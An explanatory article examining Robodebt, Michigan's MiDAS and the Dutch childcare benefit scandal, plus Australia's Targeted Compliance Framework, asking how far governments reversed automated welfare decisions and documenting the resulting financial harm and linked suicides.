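# Reversible systems, irreversible harm: what Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal show about taking decisions back from machines

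## What were the three systems, and why might they be called reversible?

Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch childcare benefit recoveries were government programmes for finding and reclaiming benefits that people had supposedly received without being entitled to them. Australia ran Robodebt from 2015 to 2019 against people who had received social security. The US state of Michigan used MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) from October 2013 to August 2015 to issue automatic fraud findings against people who had claimed unemployment benefit. The Dutch tax authority reclaimed childcare benefit from parents from the mid-2000s until 2019, often because of small paperwork errors. All three made false or unlawful demands on thousands of people, many of whom already had little money.

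All three governments eventually stopped the practices, cancelled debts and paid money back. By then some of the people affected were dead, and others had lost their children to foster care or institutions. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the judge who approved the latest Robodebt settlement wrote of many documented deaths connected to the debts, and of suffering that no sum of money could make good. A Dutch inquiry into the child placements, the Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen's *Erfenis van onrecht* (2025), found that the bond between these children and their parents was often seriously damaged and sometimes beyond repair. Some of these families already had serious problems before the recoveries began, however, so the debts may not have caused every placement.

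On a reassuring reading of these events, officials in each case handed a machine a public function, checking who owed the state money. The machine did it badly, people complained and sued, and the government took the job back. If that is how failed automation ends, a society can risk handing functions to machines, including AI, and take them back where the results are bad. The argument, which is tested here, depends on whether machines really did the work in these three cases and on what "taking it back" involved.

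### Robodebt

Since July 2010, Australian social security has applied its income test to each fortnight separately, as the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) explains. A person with irregular shifts may therefore be entitled to more benefit in one fortnight than in the next. Recipients reported their earnings every fortnight to Centrelink, the government's benefits service, while the tax office held totals that employers had reported for much longer periods. Centrelink had compared the two since 2004, which is a sensible way to find cases to check, but Robodebt used the comparison to calculate the debt itself.

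The method had five steps, which the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out:

1. Take the person's employment income for the year from tax-office data.
2. Spread it evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year.
3. Compare the result with what the person reported for each fortnight on benefit.
4. Where the averaged figure is higher, invite the person to prove that they did not under-report.
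5. If they fail to prove it, demand back the benefit that the supposed extra income would have ruled out.

Suppose someone works from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year, and earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, or A$13,000 in all. The job then ends, and from January to June they draw benefit and truthfully report no earnings. Step 2 divides A$13,000 by 26 and assigns A$500 to every fortnight of the year, including the 13 in which they earned nothing. They now appear to have hidden A$6,500. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned (a round figure for illustration, since the real rates varied), they receive a demand for 13 × A$250, or A$3,250, although they owe nothing. The arithmetic is correct, but the calculation wrongly assumes that the pay arrived evenly over the year.

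This example assumes that the tax record showed a job lasting all year. Where the record gave narrower dates, the software averaged over those, and errors arose when a person's work was uneven within them. Such work is common among people on benefits. Peter Whiteford, who studied averaging for the royal commission that later investigated the scheme, writes in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that averaging suits students especially badly because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. Averaging sometimes worked in a person's favour, but nobody could tell from an annual total whether it had helped or harmed them.

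The outcome then depended on step 4. Centrelink staff could previously use legal powers to get pay records from employers, but under Robodebt the agency gave up this practice and left recipients to find the evidence themselves, sometimes for jobs they had held years before. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman (Glenn, 2017), describes a Ms C, who had studied and worked casually for several employers in 2013. One employer had since closed and another had archived its records. The system assessed her debt at A$4,386.09, and a debt collection agency demanded immediate payment. When staff reassessed the case by hand, the figure fell to A$507.55.

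Dropping the inquiries to employers was also a major reason the scheme was cheap to run. Data matching had turned up about 300,000 discrepancies a year, but staff could investigate only the 20,000 or so that looked most serious. For 2016–17 the department planned about 783,000 interventions, nearly forty times as many as staff had been able to investigate in a year.

By Glenn's account, staff applied the Robodebt approach by hand for the first year, to 100,000 discrepancies, although both Federal Court judgments describe an automated system from July 2015. A trial release of 1,000 cases followed in July 2016, and full automation that September. During the manual year, everyone who answered a letter spoke to an officer who could listen to an explanation and use some judgement, whereas the online system was designed to work without that conversation.

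The government later admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts that rested on averaging alone. According to the Federal Court of Australia, it had asserted at least A$1.763 billion of these debts against about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from some 381,000. The 433,000 figure is the appropriate one for unlawful averaged debts, though some sources give higher counts. The class action covered about 648,000 people, including many whose debts Centrelink had calculated from payslips and bank statements they sent in after receiving a Robodebt letter. Albanese, the prime minister when the royal commission reported, spoke of more than 500,000 victims (*Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*).

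### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency bought MiDAS to replace a 30-year-old mainframe. The agency also badly needed money. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* reports that unemployment in the state peaked at 15.3 percent after the 2008 financial crisis, that the agency owed the federal government US$3.8 billion in 2010, and that state auditors had criticised it for failing to collect fraud penalties for more than three years.

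The new system, MiDAS, handled employers' taxes and workers' benefits, and decided who had committed fraud. FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016) reports that a state document described it as designed to run without human intervention. The report also describes one way the false charges arose, in which MiDAS approved a claim, paid it, and later reversed the approval, leaving the claimant with a fraud charge and a demand for the money.

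Mismatched pay figures could have the same result. Northern Express (2025) describes a claimant named Martin who worked part-time while drawing benefit. She had to report her pay every week, but her employer paid her every two weeks, so she averaged it herself and reported half of each payment for each week. This was a reasonable way to fill in a form that did not fit her pay cycle. Her employer, however, reported what she had actually earned in each week. The two sets of figures did not match, and MiDAS recorded fraud without anyone looking at the file.

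A fraud finding is more serious than a debt. It declares that a person was dishonest, which a mismatch between two numbers cannot establish, and in Michigan it brought penalties on top of repayment. Martin had collected only US$2,000 in benefits, but the state pursued her for restitution and penalties and took her income tax refund. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reported that others faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars. The agency also took money from people's wages. Carr writes that when lawyers began to contest the findings, neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence for them.

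Michigan Public (2022) puts the number of people wrongly accused between 2013 and 2015 at about 40,000. The 93 percent error rate often cited for MiDAS comes from a review of fraud cases, and Associated Press (2017) applies it to those in which the computer system had made the determination. A further review covered about 28,000 fraud cases from the same years. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency reversed about 47.5 percent of the cases it examined in the first months of 2017, a much lower rate but still nearly half.

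MiDAS stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015, but Bridge Michigan reported that the state was still using the system to process claims during the pandemic.

### The Dutch childcare benefit recoveries

Dutch parents who work or study can claim a benefit towards the cost of registered childcare, but must pay part of it themselves. A 2005 reform made parents, instead of childcare providers, responsible for the accuracy of the information behind a claim. In practice many parents still left the paperwork to the provider or childminder, but they remained responsible for any mistakes in it.

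Reclaiming some benefit is normal in such a scheme, because a family's income or household can change during the year. *Jeugdbescherming en de toeslagenaffaire* (2022), published by Statistics Netherlands (CBS), describes the practices that made these recoveries ruinous. Under "all or nothing", officials reclaimed the benefit for the entire year if they found any defect, such as a missing signature or a parental contribution not paid in full. A family that had received €12,000 and paid €400 too little of its own share would have to repay the full €12,000. Under an approach called "80/20", officials also dealt with parents in groups, which exposed innocent parents to intensive checks.

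Parents given the label "intent or gross negligence" could not get a payment plan suited to their means. The rule was hardest on the people least able to pay, because families that could have repaid a large debt in small instalments over several years lost that option.

Political pressure led to this harsher approach. The Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen traces it to years of public alarm over benefit fraud, which produced stricter laws in 2013 and 2014. Officials came to treat small administrative errors, including those made by childcare providers, as proof of fraud, and gave parents no chance to defend themselves.

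Software played a limited part in the Dutch scandal. From 2013 the tax authority used a statistical model to estimate, from past cases, which applications were likely to contain errors. It sent those with the highest risk scores to officials for checking, so a high score could bring a family under scrutiny it would otherwise have escaped. But the model did not set the size of a clawback or refuse anyone a payment plan, and CBS dates the start of the problems to about 2004, years before the model was in use.

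By July 2022 the Dutch government had recognised more than 25,000 people as victims. The count covers parents who had applied for childcare benefit and excludes their children and most of their partners.

### How much of this was the machine?

None of the three was AI in today's sense. Robodebt did a division and a comparison and sent automatic letters. The technology lawyer Raymond Sun, in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, calls it "not technically an AI system". MiDAS checked records against programmed rules. The Dutch risk model, which was the closest to modern machine learning, did the least damage.

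A more useful test is whether the decisions were automated, meaning that software made or largely settled them without an official considering the individual case. MiDAS's fraud findings clearly meet this test. So do Robodebt's debts from September 2016 where the recipient did not respond or could not find the payslips, though not the debts that staff had raised by hand the year before. Most of the Dutch clawbacks do not meet it, because officials made them under rules that people had written and in many cases believed in. The premise that a public function had passed to a machine is therefore sound for Michigan, mostly sound for Australia and weak for the Netherlands, where switching off the risk model would have left the all-or-nothing rule in place.

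Even in Australia, people made the decisive choices. According to royal commission findings that the Federal Court of Australia quoted in 2026, government lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and the proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official had intentionally misled officers of another department while the proposal was being prepared.

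### Four things "reversible" can mean

The other half of the argument is that governments undid what they had done, which can mean at least four things. Stopping means the system makes no new decisions. Annulment means the state cancels past decisions in law and returns the money it took under them. Restoration means putting the people affected back where they would have been without the decision. This is harder because, as one Dutch parent told the Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen, debts can be repaid sooner or later, but the time with a son was lost. Recoverable control means people and institutions keep the power to stop a system and the ability to do its work without it.

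## What was reversed, how long did it take, and did it last?

Claimants, lawyers, ombudsmen, journalists, judges and members of parliament forced the three governments to stop and repay. They had no control over the software and did not need it, because a wrong demand is visible to the person who receives it.

Automation also made some of the decisions easier to reverse. When a thousand officials each misjudge a case, somebody must reopen every file to find out what went wrong. Robodebt made the same mistake hundreds of thousands of times, so one legal argument invalidated every debt based on averaging alone, and the records behind the demands showed whom to repay. In the Dutch case, officials had made most of the decisions, so reviewers have had to go through the families' files one at a time.

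### How each practice ended

Government lawyers gave the first dated warning about Robodebt in their advice of late 2014, before the scheme began. Public complaints grew after the scheme was fully automated in September 2016. The acting Ombudsman reported in April 2017 but did not settle whether the debts were lawful. From March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard social security appeals, decided in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme. The tribunal did not publish decisions of this kind, so other recipients had no easy way to learn of them.

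In February 2019 Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, sued in the Federal Court on behalf of Madeleine Masterton. The government then cancelled her debt, which left the court with little to decide. Cancelling one person's debt in this way can keep a whole system running. Victoria Legal Aid brought a second case for Deanna Amato, whose tax refund had been taken to pay a debt calculated by averaging. On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone. Eight days later it consented to court orders declaring the demand on Amato invalid, because averaged income could not show that she owed anything. The same reasoning applied to every debt calculated this way. The government announced general refunds in May 2020 and began paying them that July.

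In April 2015, claimants, the United Auto Workers union and the Sugar Law Center, a legal non-profit, sued Michigan's unemployment agency in federal court. Four months later the agency ended automatic fraud findings, but this did not clear the people it had already accused. The Detroit Free Press' *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* (2017) describes a settlement, announced in February 2017, that required the agency to stop taking accused people's wages and tax refunds and to report for two years on its review of past cases. By then the state had confirmed that more than 20,000 of about 50,000 fraud findings were false. Some concerned claims from as far back as 2007, because the agency had run MiDAS on six years of old files. The federal case did not seek damages, which claimants pursued separately in the state courts.

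The Dutch reversal took longer and needed more people. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the tax authority's harsh treatment of 232 families whose benefit it had stopped in 2014. Members of parliament Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten pursued the matter, as did journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws. On 23 October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for benefit disputes, ruled that officials could reclaim benefit in proportion to the error. The same court had upheld the "all or nothing" rule for years, so parents who appealed through the proper route had lost.

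A parliamentary inquiry questioned ministers and officials in public in November 2020. Its report that December, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), blamed ministers, the tax authority, lawmakers and the courts. The inquiry did not stop the clawbacks, which the court had already weakened, but the government offered compensation to all recognised victims within days of the report. The government resigned in January 2021.

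| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wrong decisions | July 2015 | October 2013 | About 2004 |
| First dated warning | Late 2014, government lawyers | April 2015, federal lawsuit | August 2017, National Ombudsman |
| Who forced the stop | Recipients and Victoria Legal Aid, in the Federal Court | Claimants, a union and a legal non-profit, in federal court | Ombudsman, journalists, members of parliament, Council of State |
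| New decisions ceased | November 2019 | August 2015 | October 2019 |
| General repayment announced or agreed | May 2020 | February 2017 | December 2020 |
| First warning to stop | About 5 years | About 4 months | About 2 years |
| Stop to repayment | About 6 months | About 18 months | About 14 months |

Counting from the warning dates to the repayment dates understates how long the governments took. Michigan claimants were disputing fraud findings before anyone sued, and the Dutch wait is five years if the count starts from the families' treatment in 2014. The repayment dates mark a promise to the whole group, and individuals often waited much longer for their money.

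Even so, once these governments accepted that they were wrong, they arranged repayment within about a year and a half. In Australia and the Netherlands, most of the delay came earlier, when officials carried on despite warnings. Leaving aside the harm done during that delay, the table supports the reassuring reading reasonably well, because people without technical power made three governments stop.

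### A second Australian system

Australia has not brought back Robodebt's averaging. But it was already running another system that could take income from people on benefits, and what happened with that system is a test of whether Australia had learned to keep such systems within the law.

The Targeted Compliance Framework, which began in July 2018, penalises jobseekers who fail to attend appointments, apply for jobs or complete other tasks the government requires in return for their payments. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the framework. Private employment services supervise most jobseekers and can record a demerit when someone misses a task. Services Australia, which runs Centrelink, decides on the heaviest penalties.

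After five demerits, and two checks on whether the tasks suit the person, a jobseeker enters the "penalty zone". They lose one week's payment for the first failure there and two weeks' for the second. A third cancels the payment, and the person must wait four weeks and apply again. In 2025 most single jobseekers received no more than A$836.50 a fortnight, below the estimated poverty line of A$978, so a month without payment could quickly leave them behind on rent.

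The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (August 2025) traces the error to a one-word change in the law. Until April 2022, the law said that the government "must" reduce or cancel the payment of someone who persistently failed to meet their obligations without a reasonable excuse. Parliament changed "must" to "may", so officials now had to consider whether cancellation was the right response for each person. Someone might, for example, have missed a morning appointment but turned up later the same day.

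Nobody changed the software, and a Services Australia officer still decided only whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the officer recorded that there was none, the computer cancelled the payment at once, and no one took the further step the law now required. Between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024, the two agencies unlawfully cancelled payments to 964 people in this way. Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people made up 46 percent of them, but about 16 percent of people using the employment services.

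DEWR had believed that the new wording only described what it already did. Its policy staff assumed that the department's lawyers knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood the amendment. In April 2021, Services Australia asked about the removal of "must". DEWR replied that it intended no change to the process, and Services Australia did not pursue the matter. Later checks were also poorly placed to find the mistake. DEWR tested the software against its own business rules, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman found no assurance that it also tested it against the law. Services Australia's quality checkers also believed that automatic cancellation was lawful.

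This failure differs from Robodebt, where lawyers had warned about the method before the scheme began. Here the agencies did not notice the problem for about 17 months, a period that included the whole royal commission into Robodebt. The 2022 law had also required DEWR to write a set of protections for people using digital employment services. The department drafted them but held them back so that they would match the government's response to the royal commission.

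### Ten months from discovery to pause

Outside lawyers advising DEWR on another question pointed out the problem in September 2023. The department took almost six weeks to ask for formal advice, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations on 4 July 2024, almost ten months after it first learned of the risk. The delay left jobseekers to carry the risk of the department's legal error. The Commonwealth Ombudsman was unsure whether the department should have stopped the cancellations in September, but concluded that it knew enough to act once it had the March draft.

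DEWR's account is more favourable. In the *Secretary's opening statement to Senate Education and Employment References Committee* (2025), DEWR's head, Natalie James, said that the problem became clear in July 2024 and that the department then stopped immediately. This is accurate about the final decision but leaves out the months before it. The department did not publicly announce the pause at the time. It briefed the Ombudsman's office in late November 2024, and in February 2025 Services Australia was still sending a letter warning that a further failure could lead to cancellation.

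A government can also hesitate to stop a system, even with full legal power to do so, because so many organisations depend on it. Morton, in *Ten dead after welfare glitch ignored by government*, a February 2025 article in *The Saturday Paper*, quotes a September 2023 briefing to the employment minister about separate software faults in the same framework. Officials advised against removing the penalty zone, arguing that this would be out of proportion to the known faults, would make jobseekers less likely to engage and would reduce the number who found work. They also warned of serious effects on the private employment services, whose contracts were worth A$7 billion.

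The pause was incomplete. Another 45 people wrongly lost payments automatically afterwards, under a separate power used when someone whose payment is suspended does not re-engage with employment services within four weeks. DEWR did not pause that power until 24 September 2024, after finding that the software was starting the four-week count too early. In March 2025 it paused further penalties, and ACOSS, the Australian Council of Social Service, said the newly disclosed failures had affected more than 10,000 people. Suspensions, which hold back a payment until the person complies, continued throughout.

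Repairing the software was also difficult. Staff found a fault in April 2020 that kept people in the penalty zone too long, but they misjudged its effects because the government had relaxed the job-search rules during the pandemic. They fixed it in August and September 2023, but the repair created a new fault that wrongly penalised 73 more people. In all, DEWR counted 1,326 people affected by such defects and repaid about 1,280 of them. The consultancy Deloitte reviewed the whole system and reported in June 2025 that it could give no assurance about the software's decisions. The Parliament of Australia's *Hearings* records that James had by then apologised to a Senate committee for a system in which her department could not have full confidence.

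This was still an improvement on Robodebt. DEWR stopped the cancellations without a court order and within ten months of the first warning, whereas stopping Robodebt took about five years. The cancellations affected 964 people, compared with the 433,000 who had averaged debts under Robodebt. James also presented the wider legal review as a response to Robodebt. Australia acted faster this time, but it did not prevent software from again taking money from poor people without legal authority while the agencies in charge believed everything was in order.

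### Cancelling the cancellations

DEWR first wrote to the 964 people on 5 June 2025, eleven months after the pause. By 1 December it had recommended compensation for 651 of them, and 604 had received a total of A$872,963.80, an average of about A$1,445 each. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (December 2025), which reports these figures, concluded that the process was neither fair nor reasonable.

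The dispute was partly about what it means to undo a decision. DEWR chose to compensate only people who would have kept their payment if an official had considered their circumstances properly. This has some logic, since an official acting lawfully might still have cancelled some of the payments. But the Commonwealth Ombudsman objected that the cancellations were unlawful regardless of what a proper decision might have been, and that people had lost the money they lived on. People the department turned down had to find evidence about events up to three years old, much as Robodebt recipients had once searched for payslips. Anyone with further losses, such as interest or late fees, had to make another claim.

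The first letter did not include the date of the unlawful cancellation or the reasons for it, and the letter confirming compensation did not include the amount. DEWR accepted the recommendations that applied to it in its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025), and the government funded a wider compensation scheme that month.

### The penalties return

On 26 October 2026 DEWR restarted two parts of the framework. It can again cancel the payments of people who do not re-engage with employment services within four weeks, the power used for the 45 cancellations after the first pause. It can also suspend the payments of people who refuse suitable work or fail to start a job they have accepted. DEWR (2026) expects to resume the remaining penalties in early 2027, including the power it used unlawfully against the 964.

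James's successor, Simon Duggan, had set out the reasons in August in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* (Duggan, 2026). The department has a duty to run the system that parliament enacted, he wrote, and the work helps connect people with jobs. He made the October restart conditional on successful software testing, better guidance for officials and additional safeguards. The remaining penalties needed longer because the government had promised human involvement in key decisions and proper use of discretion where the law requires it. Shepparton News reports that he also told a Senate committee that these parts were more complex to restore.

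The timetable is consistent with the Ombudsman's main recommendation, to keep the 2022 power paused until the department had corrected the errors. But the department still had not brought the digital protections into force when cancellations resumed, more than four years after parliament required them. It had consulted on a draft in September 2026.

Five welfare and legal groups that sit on DEWR's advisory group for the framework opposed the restart. In the Antipoverty Centre's *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026), they argue that the department has not shown how its new processes prevent unlawful decisions, and that people routinely wait more than three hours on the phone for help with an unfair penalty. They say more than 80,000 payments were cancelled under the returning rules in a single year before the pause. The groups want the government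 to abolish the framework, so better software would not satisfy them, but their complaint about missing evidence does not depend on that aim. In *'Flawed and dangerous' welfare compliance reboot*, Brookes (2026) reports that the department said it was putting IT changes, guidance and training in place, and that advocates likewise objected that it had not demonstrated a remedy. The Antipoverty Centre's *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* (2026) adds that the employment minister, Amanda Rishworth, would not say she was confident that the system was lawful.

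As the penalties returned, the government invited more than 50,000 people to seek compensation, according to Cedar News' *50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions* (2026). DEWR is using its records to invite the people most likely to qualify, in batches, and others can apply without an invitation. Applicants can claim for non-financial as well as financial losses, a change from the narrower approach the Ombudsman had criticised. Economic Justice Australia, one of the five groups, estimates that the government illegally cancelled the payments of about 310,000 people. That estimate rests on the advocacy group's reading of the law, while the 50,000 are people the department considers likely to have a claim. Both figures are far larger than the 964 given when the affair became public.

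The government had therefore begun using a power again before it had finished finding and compensating the people harmed by its previous use. The stop was a pause, as the government had said from the start. Whether the repairs work will become clear only as it makes more decisions.

### The report of ten deaths

Morton's article reported that ten people had died after the framework wrongly cut off their payments. *The TCF is a serious failure of public administration*, a commentary published on the social policy blog Power to Persuade, traces the figure to government documents released under freedom of information law. Jeremy Poxon, a welfare campaigner, had requested the briefing papers Morton used.

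The ten were among the people penalised because of the software faults, not among the 964 whose cancellations ignored the 2022 law. *Govt's employment tech raises legal doubts* makes the same distinction. Morton mentions the ten together with another 41 people whom officials could not contact about compensation. The figure therefore most likely comes from officials discovering that ten people had died while trying to repay about 1,300.

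This shows that ten people died after a wrongful penalty, but not how long after or from what. Services Australia could not or would not tell Morton whether suicide or destitution was involved. The number alone also doesn't show that the penalties caused any deaths. If two in every thousand people in such a group die each year, about ten of 1,326 would die within four years even if their payments had never stopped. This calculation is only an illustration, because the real death rate may be higher or lower and the faults affected people at different times between 2018 and 2024.

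The same calculation cannot rule out that losing a month's income contributed to some of the deaths. Finding out would require the date and cause of each death, and an inquiry into what the person was going through at the time. The Ombudsman's office told Morton that it might refer matters to other authorities, but it made no finding about the deaths in its August 2025 report. When James described the faults and the repayments to senators eleven days after the article appeared, her prepared statement did not mention the deaths.

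## What is known about the suicides linked to Robodebt debts?

The evidence about deaths is stronger for Robodebt than for the Targeted Compliance Framework, because the royal commission obtained individual files and questioned the officials who had handled them. Its commissioner, Catherine Holmes, linked three suicides to the scheme and concluded that there had been others, though nobody knows how many.

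Anyone in Australia who needs support can call Lifeline on 13 11 14.

### Two deaths or three?

News accounts of Holmes's findings give different numbers. Information Age reported that the debts had contributed to the suicides of two young men, while BBC's *Robodebt* gave at least three. Both numbers come from one passage of Holmes's report, which appears in a summary released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Holmes first described the evidence of two mothers whose sons, Rhys Cauzzo and Jarrad Madgwick, had died by suicide. She then mentioned a third death, more cautiously: "another tragic death which appears to have resulted from a discrepancy letter" issued in 2017. Discrepancy letters told people that their reported income did not match their tax records.

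Holmes also found that by July 2017 the responsible minister knew of at least two suicides. One was Cauzzo's. The other was probably that of the unnamed person who had received the letter, since Madgwick did not die until 2019.

On the day the report came out, the prime minister read from a section headed "Deaths resulting from the scheme", according to the transcript *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. In that section, Holmes wrote of people who took their own lives "because of the despair the Scheme caused them". Officials had previously resisted any such link. In July 2020, a former head of the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink during most of the scheme, said it was "not correct" that Robodebt had caused suicides, according to a Guardian report listed in Suicide Prevention Australia's *SPA Submission to Royal Commission into the Robodebt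 Scheme 2023* (2023).

After Holmes reported, Suicide Prevention Australia said the scheme had contributed to distress and hardship that worsened the risk factors for suicide. This is milder than Holmes's wording but compatible with it. A false debt can drive someone who is already ill or short of money to despair, and neither wording implies that the debt was the only cause of a death.

Holmes described three deaths and was "confident that these were not the only tragedies of the kind". She knew that a number of people with alleged debts had died by suicide, and some witnesses told her that a debt demand had led them to consider suicide. Rachel Siewert, then a Greens senator, said in 2020 that at least five families believed a debt notice had contributed to a relative's suicide. The Goulburn Post reported that a Senate committee later linked at least two suicides to the scheme but could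 not tell how many more there were. These inquiries could learn of a death only if somebody connected it with the debt and was willing to talk about it, so Holmes's count of three is best read as a minimum.

### Rhys Cauzzo

Cauzzo was 28 and lived in Melbourne, where he played keyboard in a band and hoped to study furniture design. He died on 26 January 2017. His mother, Jenny Miller, found letters from a debt collection agency among his papers. Miller writes in *Rhys Cauzzo's mother on the robo-debt hearings* that the debts went back to 2010, when he was sleeping on other people's couches and had only occasional casual work. Averaging is especially unreliable for such irregular earnings.

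Miller asked the Coroners Court of Victoria for an inquest and wrote to ministers and the ombudsman, but says she was stonewalled each time. She got answers only when the royal commission obtained her son's file, about six years after his death. The file confirmed that an early form of Robodebt had produced the debt. The commission's investigators collected more than 8,000 documents relevant to his case.

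Those records showed that in September 2015, sixteen months before Cauzzo died, the department had learned that he had anxiety and depression and had reported suicidal thoughts. Staff should then have put a "vulnerability indicator" on his record, a flag that the department used to exclude some people from the scheme or treat them differently. Holmes found that these flags were hopelessly inadequate protection in any case. The department had decided, for example, that flags for released prisoners and people with heavy caring responsibilities did not matter for this purpose. Flags could also expire automatically. The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommends that staff speak to a person before removing one.

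### Jarrad Madgwick

Madgwick was 22 and applying for unemployment benefit when he learned that Centrelink wanted just under A$2,000 from him. His mother, Kathleen Madgwick, told the commission that he was visibly distressed and she could not calm him. Riotact reports that he told her he would not be paid because he owed the money. He left the house and did not return.

He died that day, 30 May 2019. In an earlier interview for the BBC's *The human cost of Australia's illegal 'robo' hunt for welfare cheats*, his mother said he had grown more and more worried over two hours about the debt and having no income. She holds the government partly responsible for his death.

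His mother also contends that Centrelink had miscalculated the debt. If it was based on averaging alone, it was unlawful. The government did not stop raising such debts until almost six months after he died. Cancelling a debt after the person has died can clear their name and return money to their family, but it cannot relieve the fear the demand caused.

The department already had reason to doubt the averaging method when Madgwick learned of his debt. On 27 March 2019 the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's own law firm, had given it draft advice that Madeleine Masterton had good prospects of winning her case against averaging. The firm recommended that the department seek advice from senior counsel, possibly the Solicitor-General, before deciding what to do about the whole scheme. Officials then took five months to prepare and send the request. Madgwick died two months after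 the draft advice arrived, while the scheme was still running.

The appeals, complaints and lawsuits that eventually ended Robodebt took months or years, and none could have helped Madgwick in two hours. Any protection for him had to be in place before he learned of the debt. The department had far more time in Cauzzo's case but failed to act on what it knew about his health.

### Where the figure of 2,030 comes from

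Many social media posts have claimed that Robodebt caused more than 2,000 deaths. McCutchan, in *No evidence to show Robodebt caused more than 2,000 deaths*, traces the claim to 2018, when Siewert asked the department how many people had died after receiving letters related to the scheme. The department answered that 2,030 people had died after being sent an "Employment Income Confirmation" letter between July 2016 and October 2018.

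The figure of 2,030 deaths covers any cause, including illness and accidents. It also includes people who never had a debt, because the letter only asked them to confirm or correct their income within 28 days. The department sent 925,000 of these letters. Of the people who died, 812 had received a debt notice after the letter. The department had classified 663 of the 2,030 as vulnerable, a category that included people experiencing homelessness, domestic violence or mental illness.

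Services Australia, the department's successor, told McCutchan that it had not recorded causes of death and that people regularly misrepresented the figure of 2,030 deaths as a count of suicides. Jane Pirkis, who directs the Centre for Mental Health at the University of Melbourne, estimated that about 6,500 people died by suicide in Australia during the period. If all 2,030 deaths had been suicides caused by Robodebt, the scheme would have accounted for almost a third of the national total, which she thought unlikely. But she did not doubt that it had led to some suicides.

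The figure is also an incomplete count of deaths after contact with the scheme, because it stops in October 2018, seven months before Madgwick died and more than a year before the government abandoned averaging.

### Why no total exists

Services Australia could not tell the commission how many people had died by suicide because of Robodebt. Holmes accepted that it was hard to see how anyone could gather this information reliably. Even a complete list of suicides among recipients would not give that number, because some of those people would have died without the scheme.

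Assuming one letter each, the 925,000 recipients were nearly 4 percent of Australia's population of about 24.5 million at the time. At the national suicide rate, based on Pirkis's figure, about 245 people in a group of that size would have died by suicide over the whole period. The department sent the letters over more than two years, so on average perhaps half the period remained after a person received one. About 120 suicides might therefore have followed a letter even if the letters had no effect. This rough estimate is probably too low, because the national population includes children and because many people claim benefits when they are ill or in crisis.

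A statistical study would therefore look for deaths above the expected number. It would need three things:

1. **Linked death records.** Researchers would have to match the department's list of recipients to official death records, which give the cause of death.
2. **A comparison group.** The best candidates are people whose income records showed similar discrepancies but whom the department had not yet contacted. Researchers would have to allow for the department's attempts to exclude vulnerable people, which could leave the uncontacted group at higher risk from the start.
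3. **Dates.** If the scheme contributed to deaths, suicides should become more common after a letter, a debt notice or a call from a debt collector than they were before it.

From February to August 2017, the department stopped applying averaged tax data to people who had received a first letter but had not started or finished their review. Researchers might use this partial pause to separate the effect of receiving a letter from the effect of receiving a debt.

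Even a careful study could miss a real effect. Suppose that 120 suicides were expected and the scheme contributed to 20 more. A total of that size commonly varies by about 11 in either direction by chance, so the 20 extra deaths would be hard to distinguish from chance variation. Finding no clear increase would therefore not contradict Holmes's findings about individual people. If a study did find a clear increase, it could estimate the number of extra deaths but not identify which deaths they were.

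In August 2023 Pirkis knew of no statistical analysis of suicides caused by the scheme. Holmes's account of three deaths therefore relies on testimony and documents about particular people. That evidence can support a link to the scheme in those cases, but it can't be used to work out a national total.

### What the minister and the department knew by July 2017

When the press reported Cauzzo's death, the department's leaders treated it as a publicity problem. Holmes examined an exchange between Kathryn Campbell, the department's head, and Malisa Golightly, a deputy, and found that they mainly wanted to distance the death from the online debt system and to "work on a narrative".

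Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, asked for an investigation. The New Daily (2023) quotes an email that his adviser sent before officials had done the work. The adviser explained that the office wanted the investigation so it could add a line to a letter saying that Tudge had investigated and was confident the department had done everything correctly.

Officials examined whether staff had followed the department's procedures, but Holmes judged this examination superficial. The officials recorded in their report what the department had learned about Cauzzo's mental health in 2015, but did not conclude that his file should have been flagged. Tudge then wrote to Miller that the department had handled her son's case "appropriately, professionally and sensitively". Holmes found that this was wrong and that the letter was misleading, according to Osborne's *Minister, officials ignored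 robodebt deaths and harm*.

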